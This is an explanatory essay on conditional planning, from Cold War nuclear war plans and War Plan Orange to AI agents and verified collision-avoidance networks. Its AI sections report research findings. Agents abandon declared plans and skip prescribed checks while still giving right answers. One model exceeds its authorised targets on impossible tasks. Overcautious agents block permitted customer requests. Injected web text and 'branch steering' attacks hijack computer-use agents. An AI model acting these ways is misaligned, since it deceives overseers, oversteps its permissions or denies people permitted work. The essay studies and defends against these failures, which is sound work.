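The third weapon adds only about six percentage points, but assigning three weapons to every target leaves planners few for anything else. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plans A "Hazard to Ourselves as Well as Our Enemy"* (2004) reports that a Soviet city the size of Nagasaki would have received three 80-kiloton bombs; the bomb that devastated Nagasaki was about 20 kilotons.

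The phrase "hazard to ourselves" in that title was a complaint from top American commanders. President Eisenhower reportedly said the plan frightened the devil out of him, and the next defense secretary, Robert McNamara, called the expected fallout "fantastic".

Planners had practical reasons to resist more options. Some weapons were supposed to destroy air defences so that bombers could reach other targets. If a president cancelled those strikes, the bombers might not get through. Bombers also needed refuelling aircraft and routes that kept them away from other American explosions, so planners had to check each new combination of targets. With only five groups of targets that a president could include or leave out, there are 31 combinations containing at least one group. In September 1961, General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, warned President Kennedy that too many options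 could cause confusion and make success less certain.

These reasons do not rule out planning a smaller attack. In the same month, during a crisis over Berlin, White House adviser Carl Kaysen circulated an alternative. *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), a memo summarizing his work, describes a small, well-coordinated surprise attack on the Soviet weapons that could reach the United States. Kennedy could discuss Kaysen's study, but it was not an operational plan with crews trained to carry it out. A surprise attack also would not have helped a president respond after the Soviet Union had fired first.

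The next plan, SIOP-63, took effect in August 1962, before the Cuban Missile Crisis. Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964) covers its preparation. The plan let a president withhold attacks on some kinds of targets, but History News Network's *U.S. nuclear war plan from 1960 was condemned by scientists* (2007) reports that it was still massively destructive.

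In 1970, President Nixon asked publicly whether a president's only option should be to kill enemy civilians in huge numbers. A Pentagon panel chaired by John Foster then reviewed the targeting (National Security Archive, 2005). Nixon ordered more limited options in January 1974, and a revised plan took effect two years later. It divided attacks into major, selected, limited and regional options. Staff then had to assign weapons and prepare orders for the smaller attacks. Presidents got a formal set of limited choices about fifteen years after the first plan.

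Outsiders cannot tell how usable those choices were. According to the same 2007 report, no SIOP had ever been declassified. Burr writes in *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* that the Pentagon repeatedly withheld the most interesting parts of the official histories and released more only after an appeal. Even the full plans would not show whether an enemy would have recognized an attack as limited and held back in return.

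### War Plan Orange and the food on Bataan

American planners began preparing for a war against Japan, which they code-named Orange, before the First World War. They kept revising the plan until the late 1930s, when broader plans replaced it. Students and staff at the Naval War College also played out the war as a game more than a hundred times, using model fleets on a floor marked out as the Pacific.

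The outline of the US plan for war with Japan changed less than its details. Planners expected Japan to quickly seize the Philippines and other American islands. The US fleet would then fight its way across the central Pacific and force Japan to surrender by cutting off its trade and bombarding it. In early versions, the fleet would sail almost directly to Manila. War games and supply studies showed that it would arrive damaged, short of fuel and far from a dockyard, so planners gradually accepted a slower advance in which the fleet would capture islands to use as bases.

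Much of the Pacific war followed this outline, but planners largely missed the atomic bomb and the extent to which aircraft carriers would replace battleships. Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, overstated the case when he said afterwards that the games had left no surprises, "absolutely nothing except the kamikaze tactics", as quoted by Quotewise. Eisenhower also overstated his case when he said that no military man or political leader he knew of had even guessed that an attack like Pearl Harbor would come. American carriers had practised a surprise air attack there in 1932, though the fleet was still unprepared when Japan attacked in 1941.

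Nimitz praised the plan for anticipating types of event, which is a generous measure of coverage. Players who fight a war in more than a hundred different ways will probably act out most of what later happens, as well as many things that never do. The games gave officers experience of the problems, but this experience did not put fuel or repair ships in the right place.

The defence of the Philippines shows how a good branch can fail for lack of supplies. Under the last Orange plan for the islands, the garrison on the main island would withdraw to the Bataan peninsula if it could not stop a Japanese landing, and hold out there to deny Japan the use of Manila Bay. The plan called for enough supplies on Bataan to last 43,000 men six months. In 1941, General Douglas MacArthur got approval for a more ambitious plan to defeat the Japanese on the beaches, and the army put much of its food in depots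 further forward.

The main landing came on 22 December, and within two days MacArthur had gone back to the withdrawal plan. The troops completed the difficult retreat but left much of the food behind. Bataan held about 80,000 soldiers and 26,000 civilians, with rations for roughly a month. MacArthur cut rations in half in early January, and the force surrendered on 9 April 1942, weakened by hunger and disease.

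Both plans were reasonable on paper, and MacArthur could switch between them with one order, but moving the food took longer. The army would have needed more food, trucks or time to stock Bataan fully and still defend the beaches. Disease and the lack of a relief force also contributed to the defeat, so nobody can say how much longer the garrison would have held out with full depots.

Leaders who fully prepare every alternative will have fewer resources left for the plan they expect to use. They can reasonably leave some alternatives unprepared, as long as whoever has to choose later knows which ones. The German staff's decision in 1913 to stop updating its plan for an eastern deployment saved work every year, but the Kaiser apparently learned of the consequences only when he asked for that deployment.

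### "Plans are worthless"

The best-known military remark on this subject is Eisenhower's "Plans are worthless, but planning is everything", as the Eisenhower Library words it, from a speech it dates to 14 November 1957. He said he had heard it long ago in the army. He was speaking to a conference of the National Defense Executive Reserve, civilians who would help run the government in an emergency. Richard Nixon later quoted a version with "useless" and "indispensable", which WIST (2010) traces to his 1962 book *Six Crises*.

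Eisenhower was making a point about training. Hely (2019) recounts in *Plans are worthless, but planning is everything* that American officers before the First World War had studied on maps of Alsace-Lorraine, on the border between France and Germany. Reformers decided the area had nothing to do with American forces and switched to maps of a place in the United States, but a few years later the army was fighting in Alsace-Lorraine.

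*Plans Are Worthless, But Planning is Everything*, by Shtar, quotes the longer passage in which Eisenhower defines an emergency as something unexpected, so it will not happen as planned. He says people should throw out the old plans and start again, but they cannot start intelligently unless they have planned beforehand.

This advice suits officials who have time to think and resources they can redirect. It is less useful when a response depends on preparations made months earlier. Moltke had spent years planning and still told the Kaiser that he could not start again. Three years after the speech, Eisenhower's own administration completed SIOP-62, which a president could not have replaced in the minutes available after a warning of attack.

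## How AI systems carry out conditional plans in tests

Researchers can give an AI system the same plan thousands of times and change one condition at a time. Most of these tests take place in simulations, where mistakes harm nobody. They are useful for comparing ways of carrying out a plan, but less useful for estimating how often an agent would fail in real work.

### A rover that checks before doing anything permanent

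In the lunar robot study by Huang and colleagues, a rover looks after an uncrewed base near the Moon's south pole. In one mission, a power unit has tripped, and it trips again within seconds of a reset because a module inside has failed. The spare listed in the inventory doesn't work. The only good modules are in units that are on, and pulling one out ruins its connector. The rover therefore needs permission from Earth, which takes about five minutes to get, and Earth will soon sink below the horizon.

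A language model proposes the steps, and a separate program decides whether each one may go ahead. The program records every relevant fact as true, false or undecided. Only measurements and a set of trusted starting facts count as knowledge. An inventory entry does not, and neither does anything the language model asserts. The program then applies three rules:

1. A reversible action may go ahead unless the program knows that one of its preconditions is false. If the attempt fails, the rover must check the doubtful facts before relying on them again.
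2. An irreversible action may go ahead only after the rover has verified every precondition. If some are undecided, the program looks for the cheapest set of checks that can settle them in time.
3. If no such set exists, the rover stops and holds.

Permission from Earth is another precondition, and the rover can check it only by asking. The rover may reach for the spare because the inventory lists it, and it would lose only seconds if the slot were empty. But it must wait for Earth to agree before pulling a module from a live unit.

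Huang and colleagues prove three guarantees:

| Guarantee | Conditions |
|---|---|
| The rover never starts an irreversible action while one of its preconditions is false, whatever the language model proposes and however wrong the inventory is | Conclusive measurements are correct, the trusted starting facts are true, and the base changes only in the ways its model allows |
| Before an irreversible action, the rover spends no more on checks than any equally safe method with the same knowledge would have to | No ordinary action, such as putting an item down, could settle the same facts |
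| Every run ends with the goal verified, or in a hold because of an irreversible action that no such method could safely carry out during the rest of the mission | The conditions for the first guarantee hold, the planner finds a valid plan whenever one exists, the goal stays within reach, the rover can observe the facts it needs, and every action has some chance of working and giving a clear result |

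The first guarantee holds whatever the language model does. The third holds only if the planner never misses a valid plan, and nobody can prove that a language model meets that condition.

The researchers first tested the rules in quick simulations, with a conventional search program as the planner. They introduced errors into its plans and the inventory, at the extreme making every plan with an irreversible action faulty or every inventory entry false. As long as the sensors were right, the rover took no hazardous action in 21,000 trials. A second rover, which used FF-Replan's approach and acted on any assumption not known to be false, took a hazardous action in about 7 percent of such trials.

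Across the whole experiment, the second rover took a hazardous action in 2,033 trials. Only 12 of those trials involved an assumption based on a false inventory entry. In 1,405 the rover had never checked the false precondition, and in 616 an earlier measurement had been inconclusive. A third rover, which checked every precondition of every action as the K-replanner does, was as safe as the first.

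In another set of trials, Earth refused about half of the requests to remove a module. The first rover waited for the answer in all 28,000 trials. In all but one trial, the rover that acted on assumptions removed the module before the answer arrived.

The researchers then ran the system in a detailed physics simulation, with the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as planner. In 58 runs, the model proposed an irreversible action with an unchecked precondition 19 times, and the researchers inserted four more such proposals. The program blocked all 23. Under FF-Replan's rule, the rover carried out all 21 such proposals, and eight were hazardous. Six times it delivered cargo to an occupied stand, and the cargo ended up on the ground, where the rover could not pick it up.

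Fifty-eight runs without a hazardous action are weak evidence of safety by themselves. By a common rule of thumb (three divided by the number of runs), the true rate of hazardous actions could still be about 5 percent. The safety claim rests mostly on the proof and the larger set of quick simulations.

### Faults outside the written procedures

The study also included two systems of the kind spacecraft already use. The first, PLEXIL, followed procedures that engineers had written by hand. The second combined PLEXIL with EUROPA, a planner that works within a task model written by engineers.

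| Missions | Rover with language model | PLEXIL | EUROPA with PLEXIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven routine missions | 19 of 21 runs | 7 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Two with wrong inventory records | 5 of 6 runs | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Seven with unforeseen faults or obstacles | 20 of 21 runs | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Six of those seven, after engineers revised the procedures | Not applicable | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The systems scored zero largely because their procedures had no suitable branch for these missions. Each system tried, then stopped and asked for a new procedure, as it should. After learning what had gone wrong, the engineers needed about 39 minutes to revise the PLEXIL procedures and under four hours to revise the other system's. When their procedures already covered the job, these systems could be much faster than the rover with the language model. They took about 8 minutes to make a routine delivery,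 while the rover took 20.

The safety rule had little effect on how many missions the rover finished. On the nine non-routine missions, it completed 25 of 27 runs under the mixed rule, 25 when it checked everything and 24 when it acted on assumptions. The median run took 1.10 times as long as the fastest run on the same mission under the mixed rule, and 1.50 times as long when the rover checked everything. The rover succeeded with unforeseen faults because the language model could work out a repair, and the rule limited the permanent damage the model could do while doing so.

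### When the sensors are wrong

The safety guarantee depends on correct measurements, so the researchers also added random errors to the sensor readings. The rover under the mixed rule took no hazardous action in 5,000 trials with error rates up to 2 percent. It took a hazardous action in 2 of 1,000 trials at a 5 percent error rate and in 4 of 1,000 at 10 percent. In the physics simulation, 0.72 percent of sensed values were wrong. Most errors are harmless because they do not concern a precondition of an irreversible action.

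These errors were independent of one another, however. On the Moon, a long shadow could mislead a camera several times in a row, and a second look would not help. Huang and colleagues say they still need to test shadows and related sensor errors, as well as other planning models. They also stopped the mission clock while the language model was processing, which took about 12 minutes in the median run.

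The rule also protects only against actions classed as irreversible. The list of irreversible actions had two entries, removing a module from a live unit and handing over cargo. Picking up and carrying an item counted as reversible, but the rover could not retrieve anything it dropped on the ground. Five of the 58 runs failed because an item ended up where the rover could not pick it up. Whoever approves such a list should ask what happens if an action classed as reversible goes wrong halfway through.

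### Plans that agents declare and then leave

In the lunar study, a program stood between the language model and the rover, but many AI agents have no such program. They write a plan, keep it in view and then choose each action themselves. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested three models that worked this way. The tests covered household tasks in a simulated home, software repairs and two sets of website tasks. An automatic checker counted a plan as kept if the agent carried out all the checkable steps in the declared order, even if it took other actions in between.

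| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 27% | 24% | 22% |
| Websites (Mind2Web) | 45% | 36% | 28% |
| Websites (WebArena) | 68% | 42% | 61% |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 25% | 24% | 12% |

The agents kept to longer plans less often. On household tasks, they kept to 37 to 50 percent of plans with four or five steps, 5 to 21 percent of those with six or seven, and almost none of those with eight or more.

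The percentages are rough. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the checker's agreement with two human raters was 0.31 and 0.34. The raters' agreement with each other was only 0.35, so even people found it hard to tell whether an agent had followed its plan. Leaving a plan can also be sensible, as it was for the reactor crews who skipped steps that would have undone a repair. But an approver who signed the declared plan would often have approved something different from what the agent did.

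Oota and colleagues then built programs that enforced a chosen type of plan. With the best type, DeepSeek-V4's success rate rose from 48 to 92 percent on household tasks and from 36 to 44 percent on software repairs. Part of the gain on household tasks probably came from extra attempts, because the best type for those tasks involved trying several plans and selecting the most promising result. When the same model had to follow one fixed plan without revision, its success rate on household tasks rose only to 56 percent.

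A language model rated the quality of the household plans, and its ratings had almost no relation to whether the agent succeeded (the correlation never exceeded 0.18). A human expert might judge better, but approving a plan because it reads well evidently doesn't ensure that it will work.

### Treating a probability as a fact

An agent also has to decide how far ahead to plan before it looks around. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared two approaches with three language models. Cautious agents planned only from what they had observed. Bold agents filled in every missing fact with an assumption, planned all the way to the goal and replanned when an action failed.

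In one test, bold and cautious agents searched for a coin in a building with nine rooms. Their success rates were similar. The bold agents sometimes received statistics about the layout, such as an 86 percent chance that room 2 is directly east of room 1. With these statistics, they needed about 40 percent fewer calls to the language model than the cautious agents, but more of their attempts failed. Without them, they saved few calls and failed far more often.

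Some of the bold agents wrote a formal description of the building instead of a plan, and a conventional planning program used it to find the route. In these descriptions, the models entered likely connections as certain, more often when the stated probability was higher. The researchers had told these agents to assume something for every missing fact, so this partly reflects the instructions.

Describing a likely connection as certain can still do harm. If a route depends on five connections, each with an independent 86 percent chance of existing, the whole route has only a 47 percent chance of working. The description would present the route as certain, so an approver would see no sign of the doubt. All the statistics in the experiment were accurate, so the experiment does not show how much harm inaccurate ones would do.

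A failed action changed nothing in these simulations. The researchers recommend the cautious approach where failures are serious or irreversible, but they did not test it there. They also tried agents that began boldly and became cautious after a set number of failures. Among the agents that wrote plans directly, this reduced failed attempts with almost no increase in calls. Waiting for failures would be a poor rule if the first one could ruin the equipment, which is why the lunar rover's rule applies to each action separately.

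### Following a written procedure

Agents that handle customer requests or check documents usually receive a procedure someone else wrote. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) ran 15,475 trials with four models and business procedures from 13 areas of work. They either gave the model the whole procedure at once or had a server release each new step after the model had reported on the previous one.

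When the models could see the whole procedure, they sometimes gave the right answer without carrying out the prescribed steps. This happened in 2.1 to 4.5 percent of trials across all the procedures, but in only 0.2 or 0.3 percent when they received the steps one at a time. On a procedure for vetting businesses, 31 to 49 percent of each model's correct answers came from runs that skipped the prescribed checks. A test that scored only the answers would have counted these runs as successes.

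The measure was lenient, because a model counted as following the procedure if it used at least half of the expected tools, in any order. When Schabert and Peters required every tool, two of the stronger models did slightly worse if they were given the steps one at a time.

The smallest model benefited most: its rate of correct answers backed by the procedure rose by 6.5 percentage points. The three larger models lost 2.5 to 4.7 points in overall accuracy, and accuracy also fell on branching procedures that required looking ahead. A model that is given only the current step cannot use the rest of the procedure to correct its mistakes.

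In *Compile, Then Page*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) rewrote customer-service procedures as something close to computer code. This raised the score on banking tasks from 70.4 to 86.4, and having a program guide the model through the code raised it to 92.8. But the guidance made weak models perform worse, while Schabert and Peters found that their weakest model improved. Controlling an agent step by step may therefore help or hinder a weak model, depending on how the control works.

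The strictest of these tests, *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), has 120 customer-service tasks in regulated fields such as banking and healthcare. For example, if a customer phones a bank to dispute a payment and the bank requires written confirmation, the agent must tell the customer this and say where to send it. An agent that files the dispute correctly but leaves this out has reached the right outcome without following the required process.

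Seven models each attempted every task once. They reached the right outcome in 69.3 percent of runs, but both reached it and followed the required process in only 13.8 percent. The best model, GLM-5.1, did both in 21.7 percent of its runs. In banking, the models reached the right outcome in 94 percent of runs and did both in 6 percent.

Scores were low partly because a single missed requirement failed a run. Another language model judged much of the process and agreed with a human expert on 88 percent of 120 sample runs. The expert would have failed about 30 percent of the runs the model passed, but would have passed some that it failed. The seven models tested did not include the strongest available by October 2026, so the newest agents may do considerably better. GPT-6 Astra took part only as an alternative judge.

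An agent can also apply restrictions too broadly. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) covers customer-service tasks in which the procedure allows some requests and forbids others. With the procedure in their instructions, agents correctly blocked 94 percent of the forbidden requests but completed only 64 percent of the permitted ones. Adding a second model to check each action raised the blocking rate to 98 percent but cut the completion rate to 24 percent. A high blocking rate can therefore hide a failure to do permitted work unless a test measures both.

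### Triggers that outsiders can set

Attackers can put text that looks like an instruction on a web page, and an agent that reads it may obey. One defence is to write the complete plan before the agent sees any page. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ordinary computer tasks. One model wrote the plan from the user's request alone. A second model looked at the screen and answered the plan's questions, such as whether a login page was open, but could not change the plan.

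These plans averaged about 40 branches, and roughly half of each plan went unused in any one run. The unused parts were still useful. The fuller plans completed 35 of 60 tasks within three attempts, while plans from a simpler version, which had about 11 branches and less guidance on checking and recovering from errors, completed 11.

Planning without seeing the screen greatly reduced the success rate, though. Of the tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do when it chose each step after seeing the screen, the fixed-plan system completed 28 percent on the first attempt. Given five attempts, it completed 57 percent at least once, but someone would have to identify which attempt had worked.

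A fixed plan prevents outsiders from adding actions, but they may still be able to choose which branch the agent follows. Suppose an agent's approved plan is to pay invoices marked urgent at once and send all others to a manager. Anyone who sends an invoice can mark it urgent. The agent then carries out an approved branch exactly as written, so the log of its actions contains no departure from the plan. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering.

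*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) reports that these attacks succeeded in 94.4 percent of cases against an ordinary agent and 89.5 percent against one with a fixed plan, so fixing the plan gave little protection.

The researchers then had the planner set limits on each branch before the agent read any outside text. These limits specified which sites or tools the branch could use and which values it could send, and a separate program enforced them. No attack in the benchmark succeeded against this version, which kept 97 percent of the fixed-plan agent's performance on tasks without an attack. The same researchers designed the attacks and the defence, so attackers who study the defence may find gaps that the benchmark missed.

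In the invoice example, the agent might be allowed to pay at once only if the supplier is already on the company's list and the amount is below £500. A dishonest supplier on the list could still get paid ahead of others, but could not collect £500 or more from one invoice without a manager seeing it. An approver should therefore ask who can trigger a branch and how much that person could gain at most.

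### What agents do when they are stuck

Some systems that carry out plans have a default response that the approver may not know about. *RunAgent* (Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that follows plans written in ordinary language with a few fixed commands, such as IF for a branch and GOTO for a jump. The program checks each step's result and retries if something is wrong. After a set number of failures, it lets the language model answer freely so that the plan can continue to the end.

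This is the "executor's own judgement" default, except that nobody has to approve it for the particular plan. It may do little harm in the planning and science problems the researchers used to test RunAgent, where the worst result is a wrong answer. In the pump plan, it would be like a technician who cannot test the fuse, writes down a plausible result and presses start. Later steps would then depend on a check that never took place. RunAgent logs its errors and intermediate results, so a user could discover the problem by reading the log.

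The lunar rover's program follows a stricter rule and reports success only when measurements confirm the goal. In one run, the rover had finished its task but could not obtain measurements to confirm this, so the program did not report success. When the program holds because an irreversible action is blocked, it identifies that action, which gives people on Earth a starting point for a new procedure.

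An agent that meets an obstacle may also try to get around it by exceeding its permissions. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, describes a test with very hard or impossible tasks. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised targets in 48 percent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. This is a large improvement, but the figures do not show whether a model that stayed within its limits told the user what had stopped it, which the user would need to know before approving another branch.

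## Approving a learned policy compared with approving an explicit plan

Suppose the engineer gives her technician a tablet instead of a signed sheet. He enters what he finds, and a program trained on thousands of earlier repairs shows him the next action. The program is a policy, so it gives an action for every set of readings he can enter. The engineer had read every branch of the sheet before she signed it. Approving the tablet means approving a function made of thousands of learned numbers, and she could learn almost nothing about the technician's instructions by reading them.

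Suppose a pump has stopped because of a seized bearing. A technician following an explicit plan on a sheet opens the valve, tests the fuse, presses start and sees that the pump still doesn't run. The sheet has no further instructions, so he knows that the plan doesn't cover his situation. A tablet running a learned policy would keep giving him instructions. A typical learned policy scores each permitted action and selects the highest, so it always selects one, even if the readings resemble nothing in the training data. Its designers can add "stop and ring the manager" as an action, but the policy will select that action only where training has given it the highest score.

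It can also be hard to tell where a plan stops applying. In the flooded control room, the blown fuse matched one of the sheet's triggers. But a plan can at least reveal a gap by having no branch for an event. A policy responds to every event, so its response rate doesn't measure its coverage, which counts only the responses that fit.

### From written rules to a table of scores

Regulators have approved both kinds of system for preventing collisions between aircraft. TCAS, which airliners have carried widely since the mid-1990s, tells pilots to climb or descend when a collision may be less than a minute away. Engineers wrote its logic by hand. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give a simplified version:

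1. Assume that both aircraft keep their present speed and direction. If they will soon pass too close, go on to the next step.
2. Project a standard climb and a standard descent, allowing the pilot five seconds to react. Choose the direction that gives more vertical separation.
3. In that direction, choose the mildest instruction that gives enough separation.

Many more rules handle special cases. For example, TCAS gives no instruction if it is very uncertain about the other aircraft's track.

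Although anyone can follow these steps, engineers can struggle to foresee how changing one rule will affect collision risk and the number of alerts, so even small changes need extensive analysis. The rules also rest on assumptions about what people will do. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed an air traffic controller whose instruction contradicted TCAS.

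TCAS's successor, ACAS X, uses a table of scores instead. Engineers build a model of how aircraft may move and how long pilots take to respond. They set a large penalty for a collision and smaller ones for alerting the pilot or reversing an instruction. A computer then works backwards from the moment of collision, one step at a time, calculating and storing the average result of each action in each situation. In flight, the system averages the stored scores over the situations consistent with its sensor readings and selects the action with the best average.

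The table contains no reasons for its answers. In a simplified example from Katz and colleagues, the best action is to give the pilot no instruction when the aircraft are safely apart, and also when they are so close that neither a climb nor a descent would help.

Regulators relied on evidence about how developers built and tested ACAS X, because they could not have read every entry in its table. The developers simulated encounters using a model based on nine months of US radar tracks, and spent 15 months adjusting the logic. They flew 279 scripted encounters with the airliner version, then used it in ordinary traffic for nine months, which led to further changes. Standards bodies published the logic, and the FAA issued requirements for equipment that uses it. TCAS had gone through a similar process, and simulations suggest that it cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one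 aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and both crews respond.

Approval did not end the checking. Both systems broadcast a report whenever they give an instruction, so agencies can look for problems in service.

### From the table to a neural network

The version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, also gives turn instructions. Its table for turns covers 120 million situations and takes up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for older certified computers. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen trained a neural network to imitate the table. The network took up only 2.4 megabytes, and its choice differed from the table's in 2 percent of situations. Decision trees of up to 100 megabytes differed from the table in more than 6 percent.

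The researchers replaced the network, which was too slow, with 45 smaller ones, one for each combination of previous instruction and time until the aircraft reach the same altitude. In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks allowed 1.45 near collisions per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.47 for the table, but they reversed their instructions slightly more often. These averages do not show which encounters the networks handle badly.

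### How many clean hours a test needs

An approver who cannot read a policy can still test it. If the policy fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about e⁻³, or 5 percent, when p is 3/n. After n clean trials, she can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n, the same rule of thumb applied earlier to tanker voyages and the lunar rover. With one failure in n trials, the limit would be about 4.7/n.

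Aviation regulators generally want any failure that could destroy an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. To show this by testing alone, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours without a failure. The world's jet airliners fly about 75 million hours a year, so the whole fleet would need about 40 years to fly that many. Strictly, the count would restart whenever the learned policy changed.

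Simulation is faster, but estimating such a small probability directly would still take billions of simulated encounters. Researchers can reduce the number by simulating dangerous encounters more often than they occur and then correcting for this in the result. The estimate still depends on the encounter model, and the 3/n limit holds only for conditions like those tested. TCAS's designers made assumptions about traffic that suited the 1990s, and the system gave more unnecessary alerts as traffic increased.

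### What the proofs covered

A proof can cover every input in a stated range. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced an algorithm for such proofs and applied it to the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Each network has 300 units, and each unit either passes on its input or outputs zero. When the state of every unit is fixed, the proof only requires solving linear equations and inequalities. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) possible combinations of states. The algorithm avoids most of this work by splitting a unit into its two cases only when other methods fail.

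The researchers checked ten properties. One was that the networks never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Seven properties held wherever the check finished, though one of those checks ran out of time on four networks. Two failed. The researchers judged one failure acceptable, and the other exposed an input on which a network was inconsistent with the table. The check of the tenth property never finished.

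One of the successful checks took about two days. These properties have since become a standard test, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) allowed programs just under two minutes for each check.

Properties like these describe a single output from a network, but avoiding a collision takes a series of outputs while both aircraft move. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) therefore analyses whole encounters, assuming perfect sensors, immediate compliance with the networks' advice and an intruder flying straight at constant speed. The method rounds positions, speeds and headings to fixed steps, then works backwards from every possible near collision to check whether the networks could have led to it.

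It usually found a near collision in less than a minute, and the researchers reproduced such cases with the original networks, without rounding. In one, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turned it back. The safety proofs covered only the rounded version at restricted speeds, for example when the aircraft itself flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second.

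These were early prototypes, not certified equipment, but they show how a clean test record can mislead. Bak and Tran also ran batches of 1.5 million random simulations. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, a batch contained 0.07 near collisions on average, so more than nine batches in ten would contain none. A tester who saw no near collisions in a batch could correctly conclude that the failure rate was below two in a million under those conditions. But dangerous encounters would still be possible, and a change in traffic could make them more common.

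A failed proof can still be useful if it shows where the policy is unsafe. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) proves that vertical collision-avoidance networks stay safe indefinitely in some scenarios, and lists the regions where they could fail in others. An approver could use those regions as triggers for switching to a different controller.

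Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, instead compared networks with the original table at every point and stored the table's answer wherever a network differed. The aircraft's computer checks this list of exceptions before using the network. In a simplified vertical system, the networks matched the table at 97.8 percent of points, leaving roughly 800,000 exceptions. The combined system matches the table at every point, including any mistakes in it, and meets several of the European regulator's objectives for learned systems. But it rounds anything between points to the nearest one, so the guarantee of a match does not fully cover the continuous movement of real aircraft.

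### Turning a policy into a tree, or demanding a proof

Researchers have also tried to turn learned policies back into plans. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, did this with an algorithm called VIPER, which produces a decision tree:

1. Run the trained network and record what it does in each situation.
2. Fit a tree to the record, giving more weight to situations in which a wrong action could do the most damage.
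3. Let the tree act, and record what the network would have done in the situations the tree reaches.
4. Add these to the record, fit a new tree and repeat. Keep the tree that performs best.

For the game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that played perfectly, while an older method needed 7,967 nodes. For a simplified version of the game, VIPER's tree had 31 nodes. That tree also played perfectly in tests, but a checking program found that it could miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. The researchers traced the fault to a poor action in one region, added a node to correct it, and proved that the repaired tree never loses.

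The original network did not have this fault, so extracting a tree can introduce errors. But the researchers had no way of knowing whether the network had other faults, whereas they could check the tree in under five seconds.

Trees stop being readable as tasks get harder. The tree for a simulated running robot needed 9,757 nodes and still scored slightly worse than the robot's network. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a computer can always list the rules behind any single decision in a deep tree, but people cannot work through the tree themselves. Later methods try to improve on VIPER. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) aims for a better balance between size and performance, and *MAVIPER* (2022) extracts trees for several agents acting together.

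An approver could require a proof about the policy instead of reading it. The AI researcher davidad proposed this for very powerful systems in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. With help from AI systems, people would write a formal model of the world and a formal list of harms to avoid. Another AI system would find a policy, and a checker would prove a limit on how likely the policy is to cause those harms. AI could suggest shortcuts to the checker, but these could affect only its speed, not the correctness of its result. The approver would then have to understand the model and the list of harms.

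Any model of the world will contain errors, so davidad wants the proof to hold for a whole set of models. Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment*, explain that this helps with known uncertainties that are hard to express as probabilities, but not with facts that nobody has considered. They also doubt that developers would accept the cost and delay. Another objection is that people are bad at judging formal statements even a few hundred lines long. davidad replies that programmers already review enormous codebases, and that the best formal descriptions may be surprisingly short. In 2024, davidad said that a later research programme, Safeguarded AI, had largely superseded this draft.

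### Watching the policy while it runs

Engineers can also limit where a policy applies by adding a detector that raises an alarm when an input differs too much from the training data, so that the executor can stop or ask for help. Such detectors can fail badly. In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues trained programs on pictures of objects such as dogs and trucks to estimate how typical an image was. The programs then rated photographs of house numbers as more typical than the kinds of pictures they had been trained on.

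False alarms are a problem even for a good detector. Suppose one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector catches 95 percent of these but also flags 5 percent of familiar inputs. Among 100,000 inputs, it would flag 95 unfamiliar and about 5,000 familiar ones. Less than 2 percent of its alarms would be real, and people would soon be tempted to ignore them.

A simple backup controller doesn't have to recognise unfamiliar inputs, because it only checks whether the policy's next action is safe. Teuber and colleagues give the example of a car following another at constant speed. A network chooses the acceleration, and a monitor allows it only if the car could still brake in time afterwards.

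Suppose the gap is closing at 10 metres per second, the car can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and the monitor checks every half second. The gap would shrink by 5 metres before the next check, and the car would then need another 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop closing it. So the monitor can let the network coast if the gap is more than 15 metres. Otherwise, the monitor brakes.

This protects against any mistake by the network, as long as the monitor's measurements and assumptions are right. If the car in front brakes hard, 15 metres may not be enough. The method also needs a fallback action that is still safe when the monitor intervenes. Braking often works for a car, but two aircraft may be too close for any manoeuvre to help. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies a related method, control barrier functions, to an F-16 jet.

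### Approving changes before anybody makes them

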